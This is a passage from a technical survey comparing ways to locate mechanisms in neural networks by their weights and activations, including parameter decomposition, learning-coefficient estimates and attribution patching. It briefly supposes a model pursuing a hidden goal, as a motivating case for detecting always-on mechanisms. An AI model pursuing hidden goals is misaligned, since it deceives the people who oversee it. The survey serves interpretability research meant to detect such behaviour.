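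They applied the method to judging sentiment, sorting questions by topic, recognising a user's intent and answering trivia questions. For the trivia task, they decomposed 133,838 examples into 2,048 components. Using human evaluation and automated analysis, they found that the components matched heuristics the model used. When several factors contributed to a behavior, NPEFF separated them better than gradient clustering and better than sparse autoencoders, which look for directions in activations. Matena and Raffel also found that moving the model's weights along a component's direction selectively disrupted that component's role in the model's processing.

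The selective disruption is the most relevant result, because it tests a direction by changing the parameters along it. But NPEFF describes how sensitive the predictions are to small parameter changes. Its components don't have to add up to the network's weights, so they may not explain how the network computes its predictions.

### A few directions for each gradient

Chrisman and colleagues decompose gradients instead of Fisher matrices. For each input, they pick a second input at random and measure the distance between the network's outputs on the two. The gradient of this distance shows how to change the weights to make the outputs more or less alike. They use this distance rather than the network's own loss because the loss gradient is close to zero in a well-trained network. In the two-weight network, the gradient of the distance points along (1, 1) or in the opposite direction whenever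 the first input contains only A, regardless of the second input.

Chrisman and colleagues' method, L3D, learns two maps. The first turns a gradient into a short list of coefficients, of which L3D keeps only the largest. The second approximately reconstructs the gradient from those coefficients. Training adjusts both maps to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original gradient. The second map's columns are the directions in parameter space, which the researchers call subnetworks.

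On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, L3D found five directions, one per feature, nearly parallel to the model's own. The rebuilt gradients still had an error of 19%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute this to inputs with several active features, which interfere with one another when there are only two dimensions, and the error was lower in a model with more dimensions. But each weight in the five-feature model belongs to one feature, so scoring single weights on each feature's inputs could also have sorted the weights by feature.

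The toy model of circuit superposition is a better test because its outputs are mixtures of its inputs and its circuits have to share weights. L3D also recovered nearly all of the structure in this model. Chrisman and colleagues then tested the method on circuits that need more than one direction per matrix and on a network that squares its inputs. They also applied it to a real transformer and an image classifier, with preliminary results.

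Gradients describe only what happens near the current weights, but measuring a mechanism's full contribution requires being able to remove it. In the five-feature model, moving far enough along a direction switched off a computation. Chrisman and colleagues report that this is less straightforward when the loss landscape is more complicated.

### Components that add up to the weights

A family of methods called parameter decomposition starts from this requirement. Braun and colleagues introduced the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025 and set three conditions for a good set of parameter components. The components must add up to the network's weights. The network must need as few of them as possible on any one input. Each must be simple, which in practice means it touches few layers and has low rank. A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ, so it reads a single direction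 v from its input and writes a single direction u to its output.

All three conditions have to hold at once. A list of a network's neurons accounts for all of its weights, but the description is long and mixes unrelated functions. Treating the whole network as one component also accounts for all the weights, and no input needs more than one component, but that component is no simpler than the network. In the two-weight network, the parts (2, 2) and (1, −1) meet all three conditions.

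To find components, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to the output for a given input. It then adds up the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's. APD recovered the known mechanisms in the five-feature model, in a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, and in one that spreads its functions over several layers.

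But each APD component takes as much memory as the whole network, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that APD finds the right answer only for a narrow range of settings, including a value of k that nobody would know in advance for a real model. Gradient estimates can also poorly predict the effect of an ablation. Stochastic parameter decomposition, or SPD, replaces whole components with subcomponents, rank-one pieces of a single matrix that one can group later, and replaces the gradient estimate with a quantity called causal importance.

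Causal importance is a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. A subcomponent has to stay if its g is 1, but if its g is 0 it should be removable, wholly or partly, along with any of the other unimportant ones, without changing the output. A small trained network predicts g. During training, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, runs the network with the altered weights, and compares the output with the original. A penalty pushes g towards 0, so g can stay high only where removing the subcomponent would change the output.

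Unlike a Fisher score, g depends on the input and is assigned to a direction in parameter space. It also comes from actual ablations, including large ones, so it doesn't require the loss to be quadratic.

### Searching for the worst ablation

Requiring that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination rules out one kind of misleading decomposition. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, which doubles every input. A decomposition could split this weight into 2 + 2 − 2, with the first piece labeled important on inputs about cats, the second on inputs about dogs, and the third never. On every input, keeping only the important piece would give the right answer, even though the network has no separate mechanisms for cats and dogs.

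The problem appears under partial ablation. The second and third pieces are supposed to be irrelevant on an input about cats, but removing only the third leaves a weight of 4. If SPD scales both pieces by random amounts and the input is 1, the squared error is 2/3 on average and 4 in the worst case.

A third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches directly for the worst-case ablation. An optimizer chooses how much to ablate each unimportant subcomponent to maximize the error, and the decomposition must keep that error small. VPD also penalizes frequent use. One subcomponent that is important on half of all inputs incurs a slightly larger penalty than the total for two that are each important on a quarter, which encourages VPD to split subcomponents that perform several functions.

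This test can be too strict. Suppose that 100 inactive circuits each add a little noise to an output, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1, so the noise cancels. Scaling the circuits by random amounts typically shifts the output by about 0.3. An optimizer that removes only the negative ones shifts it by 5, although none of the circuits was doing anything useful. Braun and colleagues discuss this problem, and in their standard evaluation the optimizer must use the same ablations for a whole batch of inputs. This makes the noise on a particular input harder to exploit, but the optimizer can still exploit systematic faults in the decomposition. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

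### Decomposing a language model

In 2026, Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 internal weight matrices, but not the tables that translate words into activations and back. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000. On average, 205 of them had any causal importance at a given position in the text.

A matrix therefore contains about 415 live subcomponents on average, and each of its weights is the sum of their contributions. Even the second layer's query matrix, which helps determine which positions its attention heads attend to, has 15. If the decomposition is roughly right, an importance score for one of these weights combines its importance to many mechanisms, most of which are irrelevant to the current input.

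How well the subcomponents reproduce the model depends on which of them are active:

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones scaled by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with a causal importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last line means that the important subcomponents alone predict text as well as the original model did after 11.8% of its training. Worst-case ablations do more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, and 40 after 320 steps. Some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Braun and colleagues think a better search during training would make the decomposition more robust.

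The subcomponents often span several attention heads. Five of the six heads in the second layer pay some attention to the previous word, and one pair of subcomponents, a query and a key, seems to produce this behavior in all five. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing most others changed little. A more specialized pair links forms of "to be" to an earlier "it" or "there", as in "there is", and lies mainly in two heads. Both examples support the view that the units are directions in parameter space rather than parts of the architecture.

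Braun and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which are separate networks that imitate a layer using a small number of active units. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's activations. When they trained transcoders on the final output too, the best of them raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. These transcoders had trained with the original model's activations as input. When their input already contained errors from earlier replacements, they raised the loss by about 3, while VPD's increase was about the same in both cases.

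That stability is good evidence that VPD's pieces are parts of the model's own computation and not a substitute for it. The comparison of losses is less conclusive, partly because the transcoders trained on 500 million tokens, while VPD's training processed about 13 billion.

If the subcomponents are the model's real mechanisms, separate runs of VPD should find the same ones. Braun and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in a run with a different random seed. The average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write, 0.52 for those they read, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type, and those trained on the final output scored 0.44 or 0.35. The VPD runs partly agree, but they are far from finding the same set of mechanisms each time.

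This also weakens one argument for the method, that it splits features less than transcoders do. Transcoders tend to break one feature into several narrower ones when they have more units available. In one comparison, 57% of a small transcoder's units had more than one match in a larger transcoder, compared with 2.7% for VPD. But a match required a similarity above 0.5, and the average best match between two VPD runs is about 0.48, so many subcomponents probably had no match at all. Better evidence for the argument is that VPD used about the same number of subcomponents when it had room for eight times as many.

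### Subnetworks that only seem sufficient

The adversarial search had its most striking effect when Braun and colleagues tried to isolate single behaviors. For example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, at first by switching off all the others.

Six subcomponents were enough to predict "her". Four of them carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and signal that a pronoun may follow. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. Restoring random amounts of the other subcomponents raised it to 0.969. By the usual standards, this circuit is complete and easy to understand.

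An optimizer then chose which of the other subcomponents to restore, and by how much, and the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Repeating the search with the optimizer active throughout gave a circuit of 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 under the worst ablations the optimizer could find. The six subcomponents are sufficient to produce "her", but they leave out the parts that suppress competing predictions. They had also outperformed the full model, which was already a warning sign, because an accurate account of the computation would have reproduced the model's uncertainty too.

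The same thing happened with brackets. The model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Simple ablation found a circuit of 14 subcomponents, and the adversarial search found one of 158. In the full model, removing the second layer's attention outputs at the last position cut the probability to 0.015. In the network reduced to the larger circuit, with everything else switched off, the same removal left the probability at almost 1. The removal cut it again, to 0.021, only when the optimizer was free to restore other parts.

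Interference noise could explain some of these failures, since a search on one prompt can exploit chance features of that prompt. Braun and colleagues tried to prevent this by letting the optimizer adjust only subcomponents that already had some causal importance on the prompt. They conclude that the problem probably affects much of the earlier work that found subnetworks by switching off the rest of the network. The same concern applies to importance scores validated this way. If a skill survives the deletion of all low-scoring weights, the remaining weights can produce it, but the deleted ones may still have taken part in the original computation.

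### Editing a mechanism by hand

If subcomponents are mechanisms, changing one should change one behavior. Braun and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with the one that raises the probability of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, while its predictions after colons in other contexts stayed mostly the same.

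For comparison, Braun and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the same matrix, to do the same job. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but did more harm to text in general. An adapter trained on 947 examples was better on both counts. The manual edit needed no training beyond the decomposition, and its effect can be explained. But they acknowledge that they picked a favorable case, because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted entirely to emoticons.

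### When shared weights don't add up

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's weights are a sum of its mechanisms. Olah and colleagues doubt this, and name APD as a method that depends on it. In their example, a single weight of 2 doubles two opposite features. If each feature had its own component of 2, the components would sum to 4. A third component of −2 would correct the total, but this is the same false decomposition that partial ablation rules out. Olah and colleagues suggest that shared weights may sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum, which would give the correct weight of 2 in this example.

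One reply is to call the shared weight a single component that serves two features. Olah and colleagues anticipate this reply and think it works for their simplest case. It seems less natural to them when features are not exactly opposite, because the circuits then only partly share weights and would work best with different values for them.

Similarly, Braun and colleagues found that some of their subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed along the reading direction and the other when they pointed against it. They added the penalty on frequent use partly for this reason. The penalty can help when a subcomponent is the sum of two separable parts, but it can't split the weight in Olah's example, because no two parts that add up to 2 will each double a feature. The objection still holds for circuits of that kind, and nobody has measured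 how common they are in trained models.

A related concern is that the effect of one subcomponent can depend on which others are active, because the layers of a language model contain nonlinear functions. A list of components doesn't describe that dependence. Braun and colleagues answer that unrelated circuits should tend not to affect each other, since any interaction would be a source of errors. They also roughly measured how often two subcomponents strongly feed the same neurons at the same time. The result suggested that interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but Braun and colleagues call the evidence far from definitive.

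### Mechanisms that are always on

VPD separates mechanisms by when the network needs them, so it works best when each is needed on only a small part of the text. That could be a serious weakness, because some of the most important computations may run nearly all the time. A model pursuing a hidden goal, for instance, might use that goal at every word.

VPD can find mechanisms that a network uses almost constantly. It found the two subcomponents behind attention to the previous word, which were causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. It has difficulty when several circuits in the same layer are always active together. If no input requires one circuit without the others, ablation can't show that they are separate, and the penalty on frequent use gives no reason to split them. Circuits that are active often but not always should be separable in principle, but it is unclear how well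 the optimization separates them in practice.

A mechanism may span several matrices, so Braun and colleagues grouped subcomponents that tended to be important at the same position in a text. This grouping can miss circuits whose parts act at different positions, which happens whenever attention moves information between words. Braun and colleagues seldom used the groups in their analysis because most subcomponents made sense on their own.

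VPD also takes a lot of compute. It needs a second network to predict causal importance, and the one Braun and colleagues used had a width of 2,048, against 768 for the model under study. It also has to search for harmful ablations at every training step. The model under study has 67 million parameters, only about half as many as GPT-2 Small. Braun and colleagues expect that larger models will require better search methods and reveal new problems. They suggest reducing the work by decomposing a model only on text relevant to a given question, which would recover only the subcomponents relevant to that text.

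## The case for measuring degeneracy instead of curvature

Saliencies and Fisher scores both treat the loss around the trained weights as a quadratic bowl. In large networks, many directions in parameter space have no curvature because whole families of nearby weights compute the same function. The Fisher matrix is then singular, so it assigns zero sensitivity to some directions. A zero can mean that moving the weights in that direction leaves the loss unchanged, or that the loss rises too gradually at first for second derivatives to detect. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how tightly the data constrain the weights without assuming that the loss is quadratic. Researchers who apply it to neural networks expect the constraints on each part of a network to reflect what that part computes.

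### Two weights with no curvature

Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, a and b, and the right answer is always zero. The loss is

L = (ab)²

The loss a²b² has second derivatives 2b² for a, 2a² for b and 4ab for the pair. All three are zero at the origin, where a = b = 0, and so is the Fisher matrix. A quadratic approximation there therefore predicts that moving the weights leaves the loss unchanged. This is correct for a move of any size in one weight alone. But if both weights move to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.0625.

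Redundancy produces the same loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a network with weights a and b, both equal to 1, and output a + b − ab. Deleting either weight leaves the output at 1, but deleting both reduces it to 0. If u and v are the changes in the two weights, the output changes by −uv, so the squared error is (uv)². Both weights have a Fisher score of zero, although the network needs at least one of them. Ablating them one at a time is misleading in the same way.

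### Counting constraints by volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a measure that handles such cases. Let V(ε) be the volume of all the weight settings near the trained weights whose loss is within ε of the trained loss. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance ε gets smaller:

λ = −lim log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε goes to 0

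If the loss rises as x² in some direction, the range of acceptable x is proportional to √ε. Halving ε divides the range by √2, so the direction adds ½ to λ. A direction in which the loss rises as x⁴ adds ¼, and one in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing. A model with d weights has λ = d/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction, and a smaller λ if some directions are degenerate.

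For (ab)², the acceptable region is a cross along both axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, its area is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The square root gives λ = ½, the same as for one ordinary constraint, whereas counting directions with positive curvature gives zero. The logarithm doesn't affect the limit, but it slows convergence. Halving ε from 0.0001 gives an estimate of 0.41 for λ instead of 0.5.

The LLC also has the advantage that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't alter it (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). But this insensitivity means that it counts constraints and doesn't measure how much a weight matters. If an output equals sθ, where θ is a weight of 1 and s is a fixed factor, the LLC is ½ for every nonzero s, yet deleting θ raises the loss by s²/2, which can be tiny or enormous.

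### Sampling near the trained weights

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling weights w near the trained weights w*, with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here n is the number of examples, β sets how strongly the sampling favors a low loss, and γ keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate is

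λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

If we ignore γ, samples along a direction with curvature h have variance 1/(nβh), so the average of ½hx² is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives ½. The same calculation for a loss of x⁴ gives ¼.

In practice, the samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). This method repeatedly takes a small gradient step to reduce the loss, pulls the weights slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise. Lau and colleagues applied their estimator to image models, language models and linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

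The pull towards w* makes the estimate depend on curvature and on the sampler's settings, even though the theoretical quantity does not. With γ included, a direction of curvature h contributes ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ), which is close to ½ for steep directions and close to zero for nearly flat ones.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced two refinements of the coefficient for studying parts of a network. The weight-refined coefficient lets one component's weights vary and freezes the rest. The data-refined coefficient uses the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. Researchers can combine them to measure how tightly code constrains a particular attention head.

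The coefficients of the parts don't generally add up to the coefficient of the whole. In another example from Ji and colleagues, the loss is (y + x²)² and the two weights together have a coefficient of ½. The coefficient of y alone is also ½ when x is frozen at zero. When y is frozen at zero, the loss is x⁴ and the coefficient of x alone is ¼, so the parts add up to ¾.

### Attention heads in a small transformer

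Wang and colleagues studied an attention-only language model with two layers of eight heads each. They first sorted the heads by behavior, using attention patterns and ablations. Two heads in the second layer were induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" occurs again, they predict "B". Three heads in the first layer attended mainly to the current or previous token. The other 11 were multigram heads, which predict common sequences of words or symbols, sometimes with gaps, such as "neither … nor".

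The researchers then estimated each head's coefficient throughout training. The heads' curves were similar at first and later diverged, and an automatic clustering of the curves matched the head types found by other means. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorized many multigrams. This fits the interpretation of the coefficient as the amount of information needed to specify a component's weights.

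The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher coefficient when measured on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialized in patterns common in code. Ablating it did the most harm to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, while the examples most affected by ablating the other head were less syntactic.

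They also found a previously undescribed circuit. They suspected that first-layer multigram heads stopped predicting some simple sequences during training and instead helped the second layer predict complicated ones. To test this, they measured the coefficient on text generated by a one-layer model, because such text contains only patterns that one layer can predict. From about the middle of the recognised training stages, the coefficient on this text fell in the first-layer multigram heads and rose in the second-layer ones.

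The coefficient showed Wang and colleagues where in the network and when in training to look, but the decisive evidence that heads in different layers worked together came from an intervention. They replaced the first-layer multigram heads' outputs with averages, but only in the input to a second-layer head that matches closing brackets. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets and had little effect on simple ones.

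In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare the coefficient with the sum of the Hessian's diagonal, the sum of the Fisher diagonal and the Hessian's rank, and conclude that the coefficient consistently works better. In other appendices, they repeat parts of the analysis with different random seeds and on Pythia-70M, a larger language model. They acknowledge that the theory assumes a minimum of the loss, which a network in training has probably not reached. Since nobody knows a transformer's true coefficients, they trust the order of the estimates more than their values.

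### Responses to changes in the data

A coefficient gives one number per component for each kind of data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, obtain a number for each component on each token, which they call a susceptibility. It describes how a component would respond if a particular token in its context became slightly more common in the training data. They calculate it from the same kind of samples:

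χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is the rise in the overall loss when only the component's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on the token, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance across samples. Suppose that when changes to a head's weights make the model worse overall, they also make it especially bad at predicting a closing bracket. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, which suggests that the head helps predict the bracket. A positive χ suggests that the head suppresses the bracket in favor of something else.

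Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a three-million-parameter model with the same architecture, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation in the susceptibilities of each layer separately. The first pattern was nearly uniform across heads and explained 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. It mostly distinguished the beginnings of words from their ends.

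The second pattern explained only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it separated the heads by function. All five heads of the known induction circuit had positive values, and all the others had negative ones. If the signs were random, a layer of eight heads would split correctly about once in 128 tries, allowing for the arbitrary overall sign. The same separation appeared in all four models trained from different random seeds. A third pattern was less clear. It had positive values on five heads, including three that match brackets, but also on one whose role was uncertain.

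This is the best evidence so far that such measures can recover a circuit without a list of functions to check. But the analysis treated the two layers separately, so it didn't find the connections between them. The heads form a group only because they respond to the same repeated sequences.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, extended the method to Pythia-14M. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters of tokens to which the heads responded similarly. One cluster contained the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and another contained words such as "thus" and "therefore". Half the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in the activations of Pythia-70M, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. However, these clusters are groups of inputs rather than weights.

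Covariances have a theoretical advantage over formulas based on curvature because they still exist when the Hessian is singular. Elliott and Murfet (2026) point out in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that the classical way to predict how a trained model responds to a change in its data uses the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist in that case. They also argue that the patterns Baker and colleagues found are direct evidence that the loss has important terms beyond the quadratic one.

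This second argument doesn't quite follow. For instance, a model might have one weight w and two equally common examples, with losses of w² and 0. The average loss is then ½w², which is exactly quadratic. If we write t for nβ and ignore γ, the first example has a susceptibility of −1/(2t²) and the second has 1/(2t²). Examples can therefore differ in susceptibility simply because their losses have different curvatures.

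### A test on the toy model of superposition

If the LLC detects circuits, it should change when a circuit forms and stay fairly steady otherwise. In 2026, one researcher tested this informally on the toy model of superposition with two hidden dimensions. The researcher looked for a sudden jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2.00, which shows the network starting to use both dimensions fully. Of 20 runs with identical settings but different random seeds, only about a quarter had the expected plateau followed by a jump. When the jump was clean, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen moments in the same run.

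The researcher then varied the sparsity. At 0.3, the network represents exactly two features in its two dimensions, so no superposition forms. Yet the LLC drifted about three times as much during training as it did at 0.7, the main setting. Features also emerged around step 700, well before the jump in rank that the LLC detected.

These results come from one person's experiments on a very small model, and they don't refute the findings about attention heads. The low rate of clean jumps mainly reflects training, since the coefficient can't detect a jump that never happens. The comparison between sparsities is also less damaging than it looks. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network still has to learn two features, and their weights should become tightly constrained with or without superposition. Each feature is also active in 70% of inputs instead of 30%, which tends to increase the curvature and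 could raise an estimate made at a finite β. Wang and colleagues compared the curves of different heads within one model, so a drift common to all the heads wouldn't explain why the types separated.

The test does undermine the simpler claim that a rising LLC signals a new circuit. Even the direction of the change is unreliable, since *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reports that the LLC fell as a small model's attention heads specialized. The claim that the LLC could give advance warning is weaker still. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have mostly matched changes in the LLC to known events after training, and nobody has shown that it can predict a transition.

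### How much is left beyond curvature

Ji and colleagues made the most demanding comparison of the LLC, Fisher information and ablation. They studied Pythia-1B on a task that required closing nested brackets. They first identified a circuit of 26 components by intervening on activations, without using any geometric measure. They then measured the geometry of all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers) at 154 points in training.

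Ji and colleagues first found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples were no longer local. Settings strict enough to prevent this produced samples that reflected only the pull towards w*, not the loss. They therefore drew random weight changes small enough to preserve the predictions.

Within that region, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. For changes of 2.5% of a weight's typical size, the average loss differed from the Fisher approximation by a median of 0.04%. At a larger setting of nβ, terms beyond the quadratic one made up 0.032% of the LLC estimate. The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on the Fisher matrix, and it counted the directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold. There was no gap between steep and flat directions, so the count kept growing with nβ without settling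 on a single value.

This is a serious problem for the claim that the LLC improves on curvature in large models. The LLC and curvature can differ completely, as the example of (ab)² shows, but they barely differed where Ji and colleagues could measure both reliably. The useful distinction in their data was between summaries of the Fisher matrix. The sum of its diagonal had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in a component's ablation effect. But it tracked the typical component's ablation effect almost as well, at 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model.

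The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component. It had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and 0.13 with the typical effect. But it worked poorly inside the circuit, where the correlation after adjusting for general trends was 0.09, compared with 0.47 outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't change the count.

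Other results are more favorable to the LLC. At the end of training, an estimate from a different sampler ranked the 144 components much as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The standard sampler, which wandered outside the local region, partly tracked the model's learning of the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.46. No local measure tracked this learning. Larger movements may therefore reveal something about computation, but the theory of the LLC doesn't explain what. All these figures come from one model and mostly from one artificial task.

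### Components chosen in advance

Researchers must decide which weights belong to the component before they can compute a refined coefficient or a susceptibility. Nearly all the results above use attention heads, although the boundaries of circuits needn't match those of heads. Testing every grouping is impractical because even 16 heads can form 65,535 groups, and each group needs its own set of samples.

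Comparing a group's joint estimate with the sum of its members' separate estimates could in principle help detect redundancy. Under a quadratic approximation, the joint estimate can't exceed the sum, and it falls below the sum when the components constrain the same directions. But the signal may be weak. The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B are highly redundant, and ablating all of them does far more damage than expected from ablating each one separately. Yet their joint estimate was only 5.8% below the sum.

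Estimates for smaller components may also be unstable. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports that in a small trained network, sampling gave stable estimates for the whole model and for individual blocks of weights, but not for single directions.

Even exact coefficients would leave out information that a circuit analysis needs. In the two-weight network from the case for directions, with weights 3 and 1, inputs with feature A require the weights to sum to 4, and inputs with feature B require their difference to be 2. The data-refined coefficient is ½ for each feature and 1 for both together, which correctly shows two independent constraints. But each weight on its own has a coefficient of ½ on both kinds of input. The coefficients therefore can't be used to identify (1, 1) as the direction for A or (1, −1) as the direction for B.

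## The case for finding circuits in activations

Researchers found most of the known circuits in language models by changing a model's activations while it processed a prompt and measuring how its prediction changed, rather than by scoring weights. Because activations depend on the input, researchers can compare two prompts that differ in one respect and look for the parts of the network that respond to the difference. Researchers often test new methods by checking whether they recover circuits found this way. Whether that test is fair for a weight score depends on how weight scores relate to activation measurements and on how reliable the circuits are.

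### Activation patching

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". This task, indirect object identification (IOI), became a standard test case because Kevin Wang and others mapped its circuit by hand in 2023. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

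Activation patching needs a clean prompt, such as the one above, and a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information, for instance because it contains three different names. It also needs a metric. For IOI this is usually the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
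2. Run it on the clean prompt again, but replace one component's output with its output on the corrupted prompt.
3. Let the later layers recompute, and record how far the metric falls.

Noising starts from the clean prompt and replaces one activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores one clean activation. To test an edge, the connection between two components, researchers replace only what the first passes to the second.

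They then keep the components or edges with the largest effects and check whether this circuit reproduces the model's behavior:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m(G) is the metric for the full model, m(C) is the metric when everything outside the circuit takes its corrupted value, and m(∅) is the metric when the whole model takes its corrupted values. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on this metric. The value can exceed 1, because the parts outside the circuit may have been making the prediction worse.

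### Estimating the effects with gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for every edge on every prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated all the effects at once with edge attribution patching (EAP). If M is the metric and e is the activation that an edge carries, replacing e with its corrupted value e′ changes the metric by roughly

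(e′ − e) · ∂M/∂e

One run on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. Syed and colleagues averaged the absolute value of each edge's estimate over many pairs of prompts and kept the edges with the highest averages.

On two of three tasks, EAP recovered hand-mapped circuits better than a slower search that used exact patching. But its estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects in the one small model where Syed and colleagues compared the two. EAP also fails if the metric is the KL divergence from the model's own predictions. That divergence is at its minimum in the unaltered model, so its gradient is zero, as the loss gradient was in the absolute-value network.

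Saturation causes similar errors. Suppose the metric is an activation a, capped at 1, and corruption lowers a from 3 to 0. The metric falls by 1, but its gradient at a = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. If a falls steadily, the gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the way and 1 for the last third, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 1, the correct size of the effect. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) recommends five points and notes that using one point gives plain EAP. It also reports that EAP-IG finds faithful circuits even though its estimates of individual effects are inaccurate.

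EAP-IG is inaccurate partly because it moves the input in equal steps, while an activation inside the network may move unevenly. Suppose an activation contributes its square to the metric, stays at 0 for the first half of the path, and then rises steadily to 1. Its true effect is 1, but EAP-IG gives 0.5, because half of the gradients in the average come from a stretch where the activation did not move. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. They proved that when a function is a sum of separate branches, their method, CEAP, ranks the branches in the order of their exact patching effects, which EAP-IG does not always do.

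Other corrections target particular failures. A component's direct effect on the output can cancel its effect through later layers, which leaves a gradient near zero. *AtP* (2024) prevents this by setting the gradient to zero at one of the later layers. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term for components whose estimates look unreliable. The method flagged 7.0% of the components in Pythia-410M and lowered the median error by 10.1%. In Gemma-2-2B, it flagged 19.0% and lowered the error by 30.1%.

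### Learned masks

A researcher can also train a mask that decides which components to keep. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, give every component a score s, which starts at zero. At each training step they choose a random number k and set

α = σ(s + c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant c makes the values of α add up to k. Each component then outputs α times its own result plus 1 − α times its stored value from the corrupted prompt. The gradient of the task loss shows how to adjust the scores. Because k changes from step to step, training produces a ranking that works for circuits of many sizes.

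The method is closely related to the gradient estimates. Arora and colleagues proved that the first gradient of the scores equals the activation difference times the gradient, apart from a constant shift, and that one average training step gives a version of integrated gradients. The method differs from the gradient estimates only after further training. The same procedure also works on weights, with the mask blending two versions of a model's weights instead of two sets of activations.

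Their learned masks lead a public benchmark for finding circuits, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. That score is the area under the faithfulness curve, so circuits that overshoot the full model score higher. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rival method and uses a measure that penalizes both overshooting and undershooting. On that measure, the learned masks scored a total of 1.0 across twelve combinations of model and task and the rival method scored 9.1, where a perfect total is 12.

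### Attribution graphs

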